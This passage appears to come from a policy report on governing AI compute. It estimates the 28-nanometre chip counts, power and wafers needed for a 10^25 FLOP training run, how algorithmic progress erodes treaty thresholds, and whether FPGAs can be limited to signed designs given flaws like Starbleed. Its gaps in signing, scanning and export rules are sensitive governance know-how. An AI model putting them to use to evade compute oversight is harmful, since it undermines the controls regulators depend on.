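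On-chip memory gets denser with each new process, but slowly. According to Cadence's summary, capacity per square millimetre at 7 nanometres is about a fifth of what ideal scaling from 65 nanometres would have given. Khazraee and colleagues note that links between chips are slower on an old process because the speed of the signalling circuits depends on the speed of the transistors. A designer can add more links to compensate, but they take up more area and use more power.

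*Defying Moore* uses the memory limit to argue that newer processes matter much less for AI than people assume. It divides a chip's running time into three parts and asks how much each would speed up if the chip moved from 12 to 3 nanometres with the same memory. In its example for language models, the chip spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, which becomes 14.5 times as fast. It spends 26% waiting for memory, which doesn't speed up at all. The other 10% goes on small operations with unavoidable delays, which become about 2.6 times as fast. The overall gain is

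1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9.

The result depends heavily on the share of time spent waiting for memory. If a well-tuned training run spent 90% of its time on arithmetic and 10% waiting for memory, the same formula would give a gain of about 6. Training large models is closer to this case than generating text for one user is, so 2.9 is probably too low for the work that training thresholds cover.

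### One training run on four chips

Completing a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a year requires chips with a combined peak speed of about 792,000 trillion operations per second, assuming each chip sustains 40% of its peak.

PC Perspective (2015) lists the Titan X's peak as 6.14 trillion operations per second at its base clock speed, while Nvidia's chief executive quoted 7.0 trillion at the launch. The card normally runs faster than its base clock, and 6.7 trillion is a reasonable middle figure. These are 32-bit operations, because the Titan X runs no faster with 16-bit numbers. The other three chips have dedicated circuits for 16-bit matrix multiplication.

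| | Titan X | Google TPU v3 | Nvidia V100 | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 28 nm | 16 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm class |
| Peak, trillion FLOP/s | 6.7 | 123 | 125 | 989 |
| Power per chip | 250 W | 450 W | 300 W | 700 W |
| Chips needed | 118,000 | 6,400 | 6,300 | 800 |
| Total power | 30 MW | 2.9 MW | 1.9 MW | 0.56 MW |
| Electricity for the year | $21 million | $2 million | $1.3 million | $0.4 million |
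| Wafers | 2,200 | 130 | 170 | 21 |

The electricity costs are based on an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and cover only the chips or cards, so cooling and the rest of the servers would add to them. The wafer counts are based on an assumed yield of 60% usable chips per wafer.

Google's first TPU doesn't appear in the table because it only runs finished networks. Google bought ordinary graphics chips for training.

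The Titan X is a poor choice even for someone limited to older manufacturing processes. Each card has only 12 gigabytes of memory and no fast link to other cards, so 118,000 of them would never reach 40% of their peak performance on a single model. The silicon would be quick to make, though. A large fab could process the 2,200 wafers needed in a few days, and they would cost $10 million to $17 million at 28-nanometre wafer prices of $4,500 to $7,600.

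### A 28-nanometre chip designed for AI

The Titan X uses about 53 times as much energy per operation as the H100. According to the first table, the difference in manufacturing process accounts for a factor of about 6.6. Nearly all of the remaining factor of 8 comes from the H100's matrix circuits and its use of shorter numbers, and a designer could build a 28-nanometre chip with both features.

No one has published a 28-nanometre chip for training large language models, but existing chips suggest how fast one could be. Google's first TPU is the strongest evidence because it was actually built at 28 nanometres. According to Jouppi and colleagues, it performs 92 trillion operations per second with 8-bit integers and runs at a quarter of that speed, or 23 trillion, with 16-bit integers. Floating-point circuits for training would take more space and power, but the TPU is fairly small, so a larger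 chip could compensate.

Another approach is to estimate how a newer AI chip would perform if it were made with an older process. At 28 nanometres, a chip the size of a TPU v3 would hold 3.2 times fewer transistors and use 2.2 times as much energy per operation. A chip the size of an H100 would hold 17 times fewer transistors and use 6.6 times as much energy per operation.

| Basis for the estimate | 16-bit operations per second, trillions | Power per chip | Chips for 10^25 FLOP in a year | Total power |
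|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU, using 16-bit integers | 23 | 75 W | 34,000 | 2.6 MW |
| TPU v3, scaled back to 28 nm | 38 | 310 W | 21,000 | 6.4 MW |
| H100, scaled back to 28 nm | 59 | 275 W | 14,000 | 3.7 MW |

A purpose-built chip would therefore be three to nine times as fast as the Titan X. The H100 estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the H100's clock speed, which would be hard to reach with 28-nanometre circuits. The TPU v3 runs at under 1 GHz, so the estimate in the middle row is the most realistic.

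Khazraee and colleagues provide a separate check. They designed complete servers for running neural networks, based on a published research accelerator, and chose the chip size and voltage that gave the lowest lifetime cost. At 28 nanometres, their server drew 7.4 watts for every trillion operations per second. Enough servers for the 10^25 run would draw 5.9 megawatts and cost about $10 million to build, plus $4.3 million for development. The same work would take 15.5 megawatts at 40 nanometres and 2.1 megawatts at 16. Their chips only ran trained networks and kept all the weights in on-chip memory, so these figures support the power estimate better than the price estimate.

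On the middle estimate, the 21,000 chips would need about 400 wafers, costing $2 million to $3 million, and the year's electricity would cost about $4.5 million. A state with its own 28-nanometre fab could make the chips with little difficulty. A company could afford them too, but it would have to get a foundry to accept a large and distinctive chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases much of its case for regulating computing hardware on how few firms can make chips at 7 nanometres and below, but a 28-nanometre AI chip could be made without any of those firms.

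Slower chips also need less memory bandwidth. An H100 has about 3.4 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for every trillion operations per second. At the same ratio, a chip performing 38 trillion operations per second would need only 130 gigabytes per second, and the Titan X's ordinary graphics memory delivers 336. The scarcity of high-bandwidth memory would therefore hinder training on 28-nanometre chips much less than it hinders attempts to copy the H100. It would still make it harder to generate text quickly from a large model.

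The quantities required become impractical at 130 nanometres, the finest process with open design kits. If the TPU v3 is scaled back to that process, and assuming a more plausible clock speed of 300 MHz, it would take 1.4 million chips, made from 28,000 wafers and drawing 53 megawatts.

### More chips in larger systems

Using more chips is the simplest way to make up for slow ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, argues that the speed of a single chip has limited strategic importance if buyers can connect many of them. IFP estimated that Chinese labs using Nvidia chips one generation older than Blackwell would pay roughly 50% more to train models and one to five times as much to run them. In 2020, CSET's *AI chips* considered older hardware and put the overall penalty in cost and speed at ten times or more, mostly because of electricity.

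Electricity alone no longer looks like such a strong barrier. The 28-nanometre cluster would use 6.4 megawatts, about 11 times as much power as the H100s, but the electricity would cost little compared with the engineering. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at almost $40 billion, and one gigawatt could power more than 150 of these clusters.

Coordination would be the harder problem. During training, chips repeatedly combine their corrections to the model, and every chip waits for the slowest. Spreading the work over 26 times as many chips means more traffic and more waiting. Processing more text between corrections can keep the chips busy, but beyond a certain point it stops reducing the number of steps the training needs. Good links between chips can also reduce this waiting. Google gave each 16-nanometre TPU v2 four dedicated links, which with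 their switching circuits took up 13% of the chip, and some of its production training jobs ran at 96% to 99% of perfect efficiency on large systems. It later connected 1,024 TPU v3s in the same way. A cluster of 21,000 slower chips would be 20 times that size, and its builders would have to develop the links, switches and compiler themselves.

Better design could reduce the number of chips needed. *Defying Moore* models Galileo, a 12-nanometre AI chip, and reports that a version sized to compete with the H100 would run 1.4 times as fast as the H100 on a set of standard inference tests and 1.1 times as fast on training. The comparison uses the 350-watt H100, which is slower than the 700-watt version, and Galileo was still slower on BERT, the only language model in the training tests. Galileo has only been simulated, and its peak of 590 trillion 16-bit operations per second is almost five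 times that of the V100, a real chip of similar size on a similar process. Scaling this optimistic model back to 28 nanometres and slowing its clock in proportion gives about 70 trillion operations per second, only slightly above the highest estimate in the table.

### Stacking memory on older logic

Chinese engineers have proposed getting around the memory limit by placing memory directly on top of the processor. In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, said that Chinese-made 14-nanometre logic combined with 18-nanometre memory could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips. He also said that a 10^21 FLOP-per-second computing centre built this way would use 85% less energy than one with a traditional architecture and cost 57% as much. Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert:domestic 14 nm logic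 and 18 nm DRAM* translates the speech.

The design relies on hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two chips directly, without solder. The contacts can be less than 10 micrometres apart, so tens of thousands or more fit in each square millimetre, and data travels only a few micrometres. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* cites an existing product, AMD's 3D V-Cache, which moves 2.5 terabytes per second this way at 0.05 picojoules per bit. That comes to about one watt. However, V-Cache holds a different, much less dense type of memory.

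Wei's proposed chip would perform 120 trillion operations per second and use about 60 watts. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* (2025) reports that Wei said this beat Nvidia's A100. The A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, so the claim could be true only of energy efficiency. Tom's Hardware calls the design hypothetical and found no evidence that China could build it with its current technology. It adds that Nvidia's B200 performs 8.3 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 2 trillion for Wei's chip.

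That last comparison may be unfair to Wei, who didn't specify how many bits each of the 120 trillion operations uses. The B200 figure is for 4-bit arithmetic. If the B200's speed halves each time the number of bits doubles, it manages about 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt. Wei's chip would match the B200 if its operations are 16-bit, but would be only a quarter as efficient if they are 4-bit.

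With 16-bit operations, the chip would have to be nearly five times as efficient as the V100. Galileo's modelled efficiency is close to that, so the claim isn't absurd, but nobody has demonstrated anything like it. The promised 85% power saving also looks doubtful. Reaching 10^21 FLOP per second would take 8.3 million of Wei's chips, drawing 500 megawatts. About a million H100s would match that while drawing 710 megawatts, so Wei's chips would save about 30%.

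Even if the chip worked as described, completing the 10^25 run in a year would take 6,600 of them, about as many as V100s. They would draw only 0.4 megawatts, so stacking would reduce power use more than the number of chips. Stacking would mainly benefit a state, because small groups and most companies could not quietly buy hybrid bonding and 14-nanometre logic.

Huawei is pursuing a similar strategy. TrendForce reports that its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has argued for "stacking and clustering" chips instead of competing node by node. The company has since proposed what it calls the Tao Law, an approach to increasing performance through stacking and advanced packaging. According to a press release reposted on SemiWiki, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called it a real breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which has worked on the same techniques for nearly ten years. Huang has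 a commercial interest in saying so, but his technical point is right because firms with access to the newest processes can also stack memory on their chips.

### Falling compute requirements

All these chip counts are for a fixed amount of arithmetic, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Hardware that is too slow today may therefore be good enough in a few years, which is the most serious reason to worry about older fabs.

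Recent estimates of the rate vary widely. *Sovereign by necessity?* says that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about 6. The Safety Report's range comes from a 2024 study rather than a new measurement, and the eight-month figure matches another 2024 result.

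The time it takes to offset a hardware disadvantage is

years = log(disadvantage) ÷ log(yearly improvement).

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Tenfold disadvantage | 28 nm AI chip (26-fold) | Titan X (148-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 4.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 2.8 times | 2.2 years | 3.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |

On the middle estimate, about three years from now 800 of the 28-nanometre chips could train a model that takes 800 H100s today. The effect on a strict treaty is even larger. A cluster at the draft MIRI treaty's limit of 16 H100s would now need 50 years to perform 10^25 operations. Just under four years from now, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in one year. About 410 of the 28-nanometre chips, or eight or nine wafers, would match that cluster.

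Small clusters may benefit more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the training budgets of notable models grew by about 4.1 times a year over the period in which researchers measured algorithmic progress. Some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Researchers may therefore have attributed some gains to the passage of time when they came from larger budgets, and someone with a small, fixed cluster would miss part of those gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for gains at a roughly constant training budget. It found that models improved by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its own capability scale, with a median of 0.4, a range too wide to settle how quickly small clusters would benefit.

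The usual reply is that developers who obey the rules also benefit from better algorithms, and keep buying faster hardware. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that hardware, spending and algorithms together multiply the effective compute of the largest training runs by about 10 a year. Hardware and spending alone multiply it by about 4, or by 5 according to the Safety Report. An ungoverned cluster that never grew would therefore fall behind by a factor of 4 to 5 every year, however quickly algorithms improved. The trend is the same for running models. The research group Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the world's total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

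This lead helps when the main concern is competition, or when the stronger side can use its AI for defence, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. It helps much less if a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon, because a better model elsewhere doesn't remove that danger.

The reply is also weakest for the agreements that would most need on-chip controls. If a treaty stopped governed developers from training larger models, their lead would stop growing and an ungoverned cluster would slowly catch up. Such a treaty would probably also slow the discovery of better algorithms, since much of that research needs large experiments, but methods already published would still be available.

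Regulators could lower their thresholds as algorithms improve. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.8 each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to 1.6 after 2.2 years to keep the AI ability it allows constant. Inspectors would then have to find clusters of about 40 of the 28-nanometre chips, which would fit on a single wafer.

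## Whether FPGAs can be made to load only approved designs

Many FPGAs can already refuse a design that lacks the right digital signature. The buyer decides whose signature the device accepts, and can leave the check off. A law could make manufacturers let a regulator decide instead, and on new devices this would take little extra hardware. Deciding what to sign would be harder, because the same circuit can often do both permitted and forbidden work. Limits on arithmetic, memory and links would be easier to check than purpose, but they wouldn't apply to most of the FPGAs people already own.

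### How an FPGA starts up

Most FPGAs lose their configuration when the power goes off, so they reload the bitstream from a separate memory chip each time they start. A small permanent circuit manages this process. In Altera's Agilex 5 family, the circuit is the Secure Device Manager, a set of three processors that run the same instructions in step. *Security*, an Altera technical brief by Frost, describes its main functions.

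The manager runs firmware signed by Altera and can check a signature on the owner's bitstream. To sign a bitstream, the owner's software reduces the whole file to a short number called a hash and combines it with a private key. The chip recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature using the matching public key. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, so the check fails. The public key can only check signatures, so reading it out of the chip wouldn't help a forger. If the owner has also encrypted the bitstream, the manager decrypts it with a secret key stored in the device. The manager then sets the FPGA's lookup tables, switches and hard blocks.

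These features exist to protect the buyer. Frost's examples of threats include contract manufacturers that copy a customer's design or build more units than the customer ordered. According to Intel's *Authentication*, which covers Altera's devices, the signature key "identifies the device owner". Once the owner programs the key into the chip's fuses, which can't be reset, the check stays on permanently. Until then, the chip accepts unsigned designs. AMD's *Versal Authentication Support* also lists a "non-secure" way to start Versal chips that requires neither a signature nor encryption.

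Some FPGAs cannot check a design's signature. An Altera employee confirmed in *MAX10 Bitstreams Authentication* that the company's MAX 10 supports encryption but not design authentication.

Buyers do not control whether the chip checks its firmware. Intel (2022) states that Stratix 10 devices always authenticate firmware, even if the owner has not turned on signatures for designs. Altera's customers therefore already accept a chip that refuses unapproved firmware, though not yet one that refuses their own unapproved designs.

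### What a governed FPGA would change

A governed FPGA would have to refuse its owner's unsigned designs. The manufacturer could enforce this by programming a regulator's public key into the fuses and turning on signature checking. AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* describes a "ransomware" scenario in which an adversary takes over a device's unused security features and stops the customer from loading legitimate designs. A regulator would lock devices in much the same way, but with legal authority and before they were sold.

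Someone would then have to approve designs. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate because it knows the bitstream format, but a government might prefer a public agency. The agency could also delegate approval to licensed companies. Versal chips have a primary and a secondary public key, according to AMD's *Asymmetric Hardware Root-of-Trust (A-HWRoT) (Authentication Required)* (2021). If the primary key authenticated the secondary one, the agency could hold the primary key and let the companies sign their own designs. This would greatly reduce the number of reviews, but the agency would have to audit the companies.

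The authority would also need to withdraw approvals, for example if it discovered that a company had lied about a design. Stratix 10 devices can cancel old firmware and designs by blowing fuses, but the device has to receive the instruction, and an evader would have no reason to pass it on. Approvals that expire, like the usage allowance in Petrie's off-switch, would avoid this problem. But many FPGAs are in industrial or medical equipment with no network connection, and a late renewal could stop a factory or a hospital scanner.

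Requiring approval would disrupt prototyping most, because each change to a test circuit needs a new bitstream. Even recompiling a design with different settings usually gives a different bitstream when the circuit does the same thing, so the authority could not approve a design once and recognise every later version by its hash. An engineer looking for a fault may need many versions in a day, and the Harvard library lab's AI agents worked this way. Waiting even an hour for each version would make this work very slow. A regulator could exempt universities and chip designers, but they are among the people best able to build an AI accelerator.

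Confidentiality would cause another dispute. Alrahis, Nassar and colleagues point out in *MaliGNNoma* (2024) that a properly encrypted bitstream looks like random data, so nobody can check it. The authority would have to see the design before encrypting it. The survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) notes that a provider able to check designs can also reverse-engineer them. A defence contractor would be reluctant to hand its circuits to a foreign manufacturer, and a Chinese company would probably refuse to hand its own to an American agency. If each country ran its own authority, the system would be only as strict as the most lenient one.

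A milder option is attestation, in which the chip gives an outside verifier cryptographic evidence of its identity and of which bitstream it has loaded. Frost presents this as a way for companies to check their own equipment, and Altera lists it for all three recent Agilex families. A regulator could use it to require reports of what has been loaded instead of prior approval, so developers would not have to wait. But a report identifies the bitstream without showing what the circuit does, and an owner could stop the reports by disconnecting the device.

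### The record of bitstream protection

Researchers have defeated bitstream protection on several generations of FPGA since 2011. The early work used side channels, which are physical traces, such as power consumption, that reveal a key. Karadağ and colleagues also list optical attacks and attacks on bugs in the security circuits. Most of these attacks required possession of the device. Starbleed, an attack announced by Ruhr University Bochum (2020), fully broke the encryption of Xilinx's 7-series. SecurityWeek reported that the attack also affected the older Virtex-6 but not the newer UltraScale chips, that it might be possible remotely, and that only new chips could fix the flaw.

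AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Series* (2024) disclosed that an attacker could load arbitrary designs onto chips that checked signatures without also enforcing encryption. Chips that enforced encryption were not vulnerable, so the fix did not require new chips. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-20570* (2024) records that the attacker needs local access. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* describes a way to recover some encrypted designs from 7-series chips, given physical access and specialised laboratory equipment. AMD advised keeping equipment that contains the chips physically secure. CASA, a German research cluster, reported another weakness to AMD and Microchip, along with a fix intended for both future and existing devices.

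Physical access is much less of an obstacle when the adversary owns the device and can keep it in a laboratory for years, so regulators should take flaws that require it more seriously. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, scores the 2024 flaw at only 3.3 out of 10, partly because the attacker has to be local. For a governed FPGA, it would be among the most serious flaws because it lets an owner load unapproved designs. The affected products include the Alveo U250, the main card in Ma and colleagues' nine-card system.

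By contrast, many of the other attacks would matter less to a regulator than to a company. A stolen decryption key reveals a secret design, but it doesn't let anyone forge a public-key signature. The exception is a device that accepts successful decryption as proof of approval. AMD's *Symmetric Hardware Root-of-Trust (S-HWRoT) Boot Mode (Encryption Required)* (2021) describes such a mode on Versal, in which fuses make the device start only from files encrypted with its stored key. A governed FPGA would do better to require public-key signatures instead.

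### How Amazon vets designs

Amazon Web Services (AWS) already has something close to mandatory approval for the cloud FPGAs it rents out through its F2 service, where customers never load their own bitstreams. According to AWS's *Amazon FPGA Images (AFIs) Guide*, the customer submits a nearly finished design, called a design checkpoint. AWS then runs the last steps and produces an encrypted, signed image that only its own FPGAs load. The process can take hours for a large design.

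On each FPGA, AWS supplies a fixed "shell" that handles system management and the connection to the host computer, and the customer's logic fills the rest. One version of the shell leaves 88% of the chip's resources to the customer. AWS says chip designers use the service to emulate new chips before manufacture, so at least some prototyping is possible under central approval.

The published checks cover electrical and operational safety. AWS rejects designs that use certain built-in blocks, "to maintain platform stability". It also rejects combinatorial loops, in which a circuit's output feeds back to its input without passing through a register. Such a loop can switch on and off very fast and draw a lot of power. Enough of them can make the supply voltage drop, which may crash the FPGA or cause errors in a neighbouring user's circuit. Alrahis and colleagues cite an estimate that downtime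 from such an attack costs the provider ten times what the attacker spends.

The loop check is based on a design's structure, regardless of what the customer intends. In *Combinatorial Loop*, a thread on AWS's forum, a customer said their design contained a possible loop that its settings would never close. AWS replied that its earlier F1 service did not allow such loops.

Nothing in the published checks would stop a customer from running a language model, and F2's FPGAs even have high-bandwidth memory. But AWS knows who is paying and can end a rental, which gives it control over customers that a manufacturer loses once it sells a device. Withdrawing an approved image is less effective than ending a rental, because deleting the image or removing someone's permission to use it prevents new loading but doesn't affect FPGAs already running it.

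### What scanners can recognise

Researchers have developed scanners that go further than AWS's published rules. The survey credits Gnad and colleagues with the first, which they called an "FPGA antivirus". Other researchers soon found harmful circuits that it missed. An updated version caught every known type of harmful circuit when tested on Lattice chips, but, like antivirus software, it may miss new ones.

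Alrahis and colleagues trained a neural network to check a design's netlist, rather than its bitstream, for circuits that cause electrical faults. They tested it on each of 115 designs after training it on the other 114. It made two mistakes, missing one harmful circuit and flagging one harmless encryption circuit. Many of the harmful designs were variants of the same few attacks, so the network had usually been trained on something similar to the one it was judging. The test is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a new kind of attack. Alrahis and colleagues also estimated that five earlier scanners would be only 67% to 86% accurate on the same designs, even if each perfectly detected the attacks it was designed for.

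Stahle-Smith, Antley and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Accelerated Line-Rate Bitstream Screening for Secure FPGA Reconfiguration*, scanned raw bitstreams for Trojans, which are malicious circuits hidden inside ordinary designs. Their method doesn't require knowing the bitstream format. The program looks for local patterns and calculates simple statistics, such as how often each byte value occurs. In one test it caught 127 Trojans and missed seven. It took 16 seconds per file on a small board, nearly all of it to calculate the statistics. They project that a dedicated circuit could do that part in under a tenth of a second.

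The same program was almost perfect at identifying the family a design belonged to, such as encryption or processors. This is the closest any of these scanners comes to identifying what a design is for. But the 1,383 bitstreams came from only 23 benchmarks, compiled in many different ways, so the training data probably included other versions of most of the test designs.

Chen and Liu (2020), in *A Deep Learning-Based FPGA Function Block Detection Method*, turned unencrypted bitstreams into images and used image-recognition software to find ten known cryptographic blocks. They left out the settings for memories and multipliers because these vary with the amount of data a block handles, but a scanner for AI accelerators would need to include them.

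| Scanner | What it examines | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alrahis and colleagues | Netlists | Circuits that cause electrical faults | 98.2% of 115 designs correct |
| Stahle-Smith and colleagues | Raw bitstreams | Trojans | F1 score of 0.91 (1 is perfect) |
| Chen and Liu | Unencrypted bitstreams | Ten known cryptographic blocks | 98.1% mean average precision |

The two scores in the last rows both combine missed detections with false alarms, but they aren't directly comparable. None of the three projects tried to detect forbidden AI work. Alrahis and colleagues' harmless examples included an artificial neural network and a Bitcoin miner, so they trained their scanner to approve both.

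### Whether a checker could recognise AI work

The best reason for optimism is that a fast AI accelerator is large and repetitive. Ma and colleagues' design did up to 60 trillion operations per second on one U250 at 600 MHz, which works out at

60 × 10^12 ÷ (2 × 600 × 10^6) = 50,000 multiply-adds per clock cycle.

A circuit that repeats the same small unit tens of thousands of times should be easy to notice. Disguising it would take up space, leaving less of the chip for arithmetic, and would probably slow the circuit down. A signing authority would have an advantage over a bitstream scanner because it could demand the source code and build the bitstream itself, as AWS does with design checkpoints.

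A grid of multiply-add units doesn't show what a design is for, though, since radio and video circuits use similar grids. Some AI designs also don't look like a grid at all. A checker trained on ordinary accelerators might well miss He and colleagues' table-lookup design, even though they weren't trying to hide it.

The tools for detecting a design that an evader has tried to hide are still immature. Karadağ and colleagues found that many methods for analysing netlists had been tested under unrealistically easy conditions, such as on circuits where the design software had not merged logic from neighbouring modules. They describe the final step, working out what a circuit is for, as largely unexplored, with only manual analysis by experts proposed so far. Stahle-Smith and colleagues leave resistance to disguised designs for future work.

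Even a very accurate checker would produce mostly false alarms if forbidden designs were rare. Suppose an authority received 100,000 bitstreams a year, 100 of them forbidden, and its checker correctly classified 98% of both forbidden and permitted designs. It would catch 98 forbidden designs and wrongly flag about 2,000 permitted ones, so fewer than one in 20 flagged designs would be forbidden. Experts would have to examine every flagged design by hand while the owners waited.

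The most fundamental problem is that a signature covers the circuit but not the software that runs on it. A soft core approved for ordinary uses can run any program, including a language model, though very slowly. About 610 copies of the small VexRiscv core would fill an FPGA with 1,186,000 lookup tables, and together they would reach roughly 3.9 TPP, about 1/4,000 of an H100 and 1/120 of Ma and colleagues' design on a U250. The real figure would be lower, since the cores would also need memory and connections.

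A programmable processor with thousands of multipliers is more worrying. A company could honestly describe it as a signal processor, get it approved and sell it, and a customer could then use it for AI. The authority could refuse any programmable design with that many multipliers, but it would then be regulating designs by size rather than purpose.

### Limits on arithmetic, memory and links

Size is much easier to check. The authority could count a design's multiply-add units, including any built from lookup tables, and multiply by the clock speed. Memory bandwidth and network links are even easier to check, because the fastest memory and network connections on large FPGAs depend on hard blocks in known positions. A rule could allow unsigned designs up to a set limit and require approval only above it. Most small devices would then need no approval.

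| Limit on | AI work it would slow most | Other users it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Training, long prompts and serving many users | Radio, video and scientific computing |
| Memory bandwidth | Generating text for one user | Data analysis and scientific computing |
| Links between devices | Training and models too large for one card | Telecoms, networking and chip emulation |

Amazon's shell suggests how a manufacturer could enforce such limits without reading every design. On a governed FPGA, the manufacturer could reserve a small part of the chip for circuits it had signed, and only these would control the fast memory and network links. The owner could load anything into the rest, so engineers could test new circuits without asking permission as long as they stayed within the limits. The AWS shell that leaves customers 88% of the chip gives a rough idea of how much space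 the signed circuits would take. Ordinary pins can also carry data, so the limits would slow communication between devices but not completely prevent it.

Limiting the links between FPGAs would do the most to prevent large clusters. One U250 running Ma and colleagues' design has about 480 TPP if its operations count as 8-bit, so about 520 cards would reach the limit of 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty. Those cards would be little use for training if they could exchange data only slowly. Chip designers would need an exemption, because they often emulate a large processor on several linked FPGAs. But emulation mainly needs ordinary logic, so the exemption could still restrict multipliers and fast memory.

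The limits would do less to stop people from running small models. Even a U250, which has no high-bandwidth memory, could generate text from an 8-billion-parameter model faster than most people read. A limit low enough to prevent that would also affect a lot of ordinary industrial equipment.

### The FPGAs already in use

A signing rule would mostly apply to new devices. Among existing devices, Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs would be the hardest to control because free design tools support many of them and the Starbleed flaw in their encryption can't be repaired.

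Newer devices could in principle be restricted to approved designs after they are sold. If the owner has never used the signature features, the fuses for a key are still blank, and Altera can update its Secure Device Manager's firmware. But someone would have to program the key into each device, and people trying to evade the controls would not do this willingly. Altera's design software automatically includes the firmware in every bitstream, so an update would reach people who kept their software current. An owner who kept an old version of the software could keep using the old firmware unless it had been cancelled on the device, and Intel leaves cancellation to the customer.

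FPGAs also have an "expected long" working life, which Frost mentions as a reason to make the firmware updatable. Ansari estimates that new AI chips would take four years to become common enough for metering. FPGAs may take longer, because their owners have less reason to replace them.

How much these older devices matter depends on what an evader wants to do. To run a small language model, an evader could buy a single card before the rule took effect, or second-hand afterwards. Collecting enough high-end cards to break even the strict treaty limit would be slow, expensive and fairly conspicuous, particularly if governments also restricted new sales.

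## Export controls on large FPGAs and China's own makers

US exporters already need a licence to send the largest FPGAs to China. The main rule is based on how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, not how much arithmetic it can do. It covers the chip in AMD's V80 card, which the newer rule on AI chips does not. Two American companies make nearly all large FPGAs, so controls on new ones would be fairly easy to impose. Chinese makers offer much smaller devices but are gaining customers. A Western control scheme would not cover their products unless China joined it.

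### Which FPGAs need a licence

eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, in its August 2026 version, puts large programmable chips in entry 3A001.a.7. An FPGA belongs there if it meets either of two conditions. One is having more than 700 single-ended digital inputs and outputs, which are connections that each carry one signal. The other is having serial transceivers, the circuits for fast links, that can together send at least 500 gigabits per second in one direction. Exporters then need a licence for China, Russia and many other countries on national security grounds. Singapore uses the same two thresholds, which come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control forum of 42 countries.

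A separate export control covers FPGAs of any size that their makers rate for the full range from −55 °C to 125 °C, as they often do for military parts.

An older version of the entry went by size instead, covering any device with more than 30,000 usable logic gates, a limit that many hobbyist FPGAs would now exceed. The current criteria suit radar and telecoms equipment, which moves a lot of data. They also suit AI controls, because large training clusters depend heavily on fast links.

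The rule has a big gap because a general exception lets exporters send these chips without a licence to many countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. Sending them on to China still requires a licence, but by then the chips may be with a trader whom neither the maker nor the US government has vetted.

Under US law, the bitstream loaded onto an FPGA can also change which export rules apply to the chip. Entry 3A001.a.7 covers unprogrammed devices, but a chip programmed for a weapon on the US munitions list comes under the much stricter rules for arms exports. This is a useful precedent for regulating bitstreams.

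The AI-chip entry, 3A090, explicitly includes field-programmable logic devices, as well as graphics chips and custom accelerators. It applies to chips with at least 4,800 TPP, and to chips with as little as 1,600 if they also have a high performance density, meaning TPP per square millimetre of advanced logic. Chips below 4,800 TPP are exempt if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

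Smaller FPGAs belong to a less restricted class, 3A991, if they have 200 to 700 inputs and outputs or perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. These need an export licence for only a few destinations. One is Russia, because the United States has required a licence since 2022 to send anything on the control list there.

An FPGA can also need a licence because of its security features. An Altera employee who posts on the company's forum as Farabi_Altera confirmed that Altera classifies one Agilex 5 device under 5A002, the entry for encryption products. A governed FPGA that checked signatures and decrypted designs might also fall under 5A002, although exporters can use a broad exception for many encryption products.

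### One AMD chip under both rules

The V80 is the most capable FPGA card in the language-model experiments described earlier. According to AMD's *Alveo V80 Data Center Accelerator Cards Data Sheet* (2024), its chip has 68 transceivers that each run at 32.75 gigabits per second, plus some faster ones. The 68 alone give

68 × 32.75 ≈ 2,200 gigabits per second,

or more than four times the limit in 3A001.a.7. The card connects only 32 of them, but even those exceed the limit twice over.

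For the AI rule, AMD's *Versal Architecture and Product Data Sheet* (2022) gives a peak of 157 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the largest chips with high-bandwidth memory. The V80's chip has the same number of multiplier blocks. Its TPP is therefore about

157 × 8 ≈ 1,260,

which is below the lowest threshold in 3A090 and about a thirteenth of an H100's.

| Rule | Threshold | V80's chip | Covered? |
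|---|---|---|---|
| 3A001.a.7 (large FPGAs) | 500 gigabits per second one way | Over 2,200 | Yes |
| 3A090 (AI chips) | At least 1,600 TPP, plus a density test | About 1,260 | No |
| 3A991.p (lighter class) | 8 trillion operations per second | 157 trillion | Only if no stricter entry applies |

TPP is also harder to determine for an FPGA than for a GPU. Under the regulation, it is calculated from the highest speed theoretically possible, which is assumed to be the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. But an FPGA's real maximum depends on the design. Ma and colleagues, for example, built extra multipliers from spare lookup tables and memories. A manufacturer could therefore stay under the threshold by advertising a conservative figure, while its customers went well over it.

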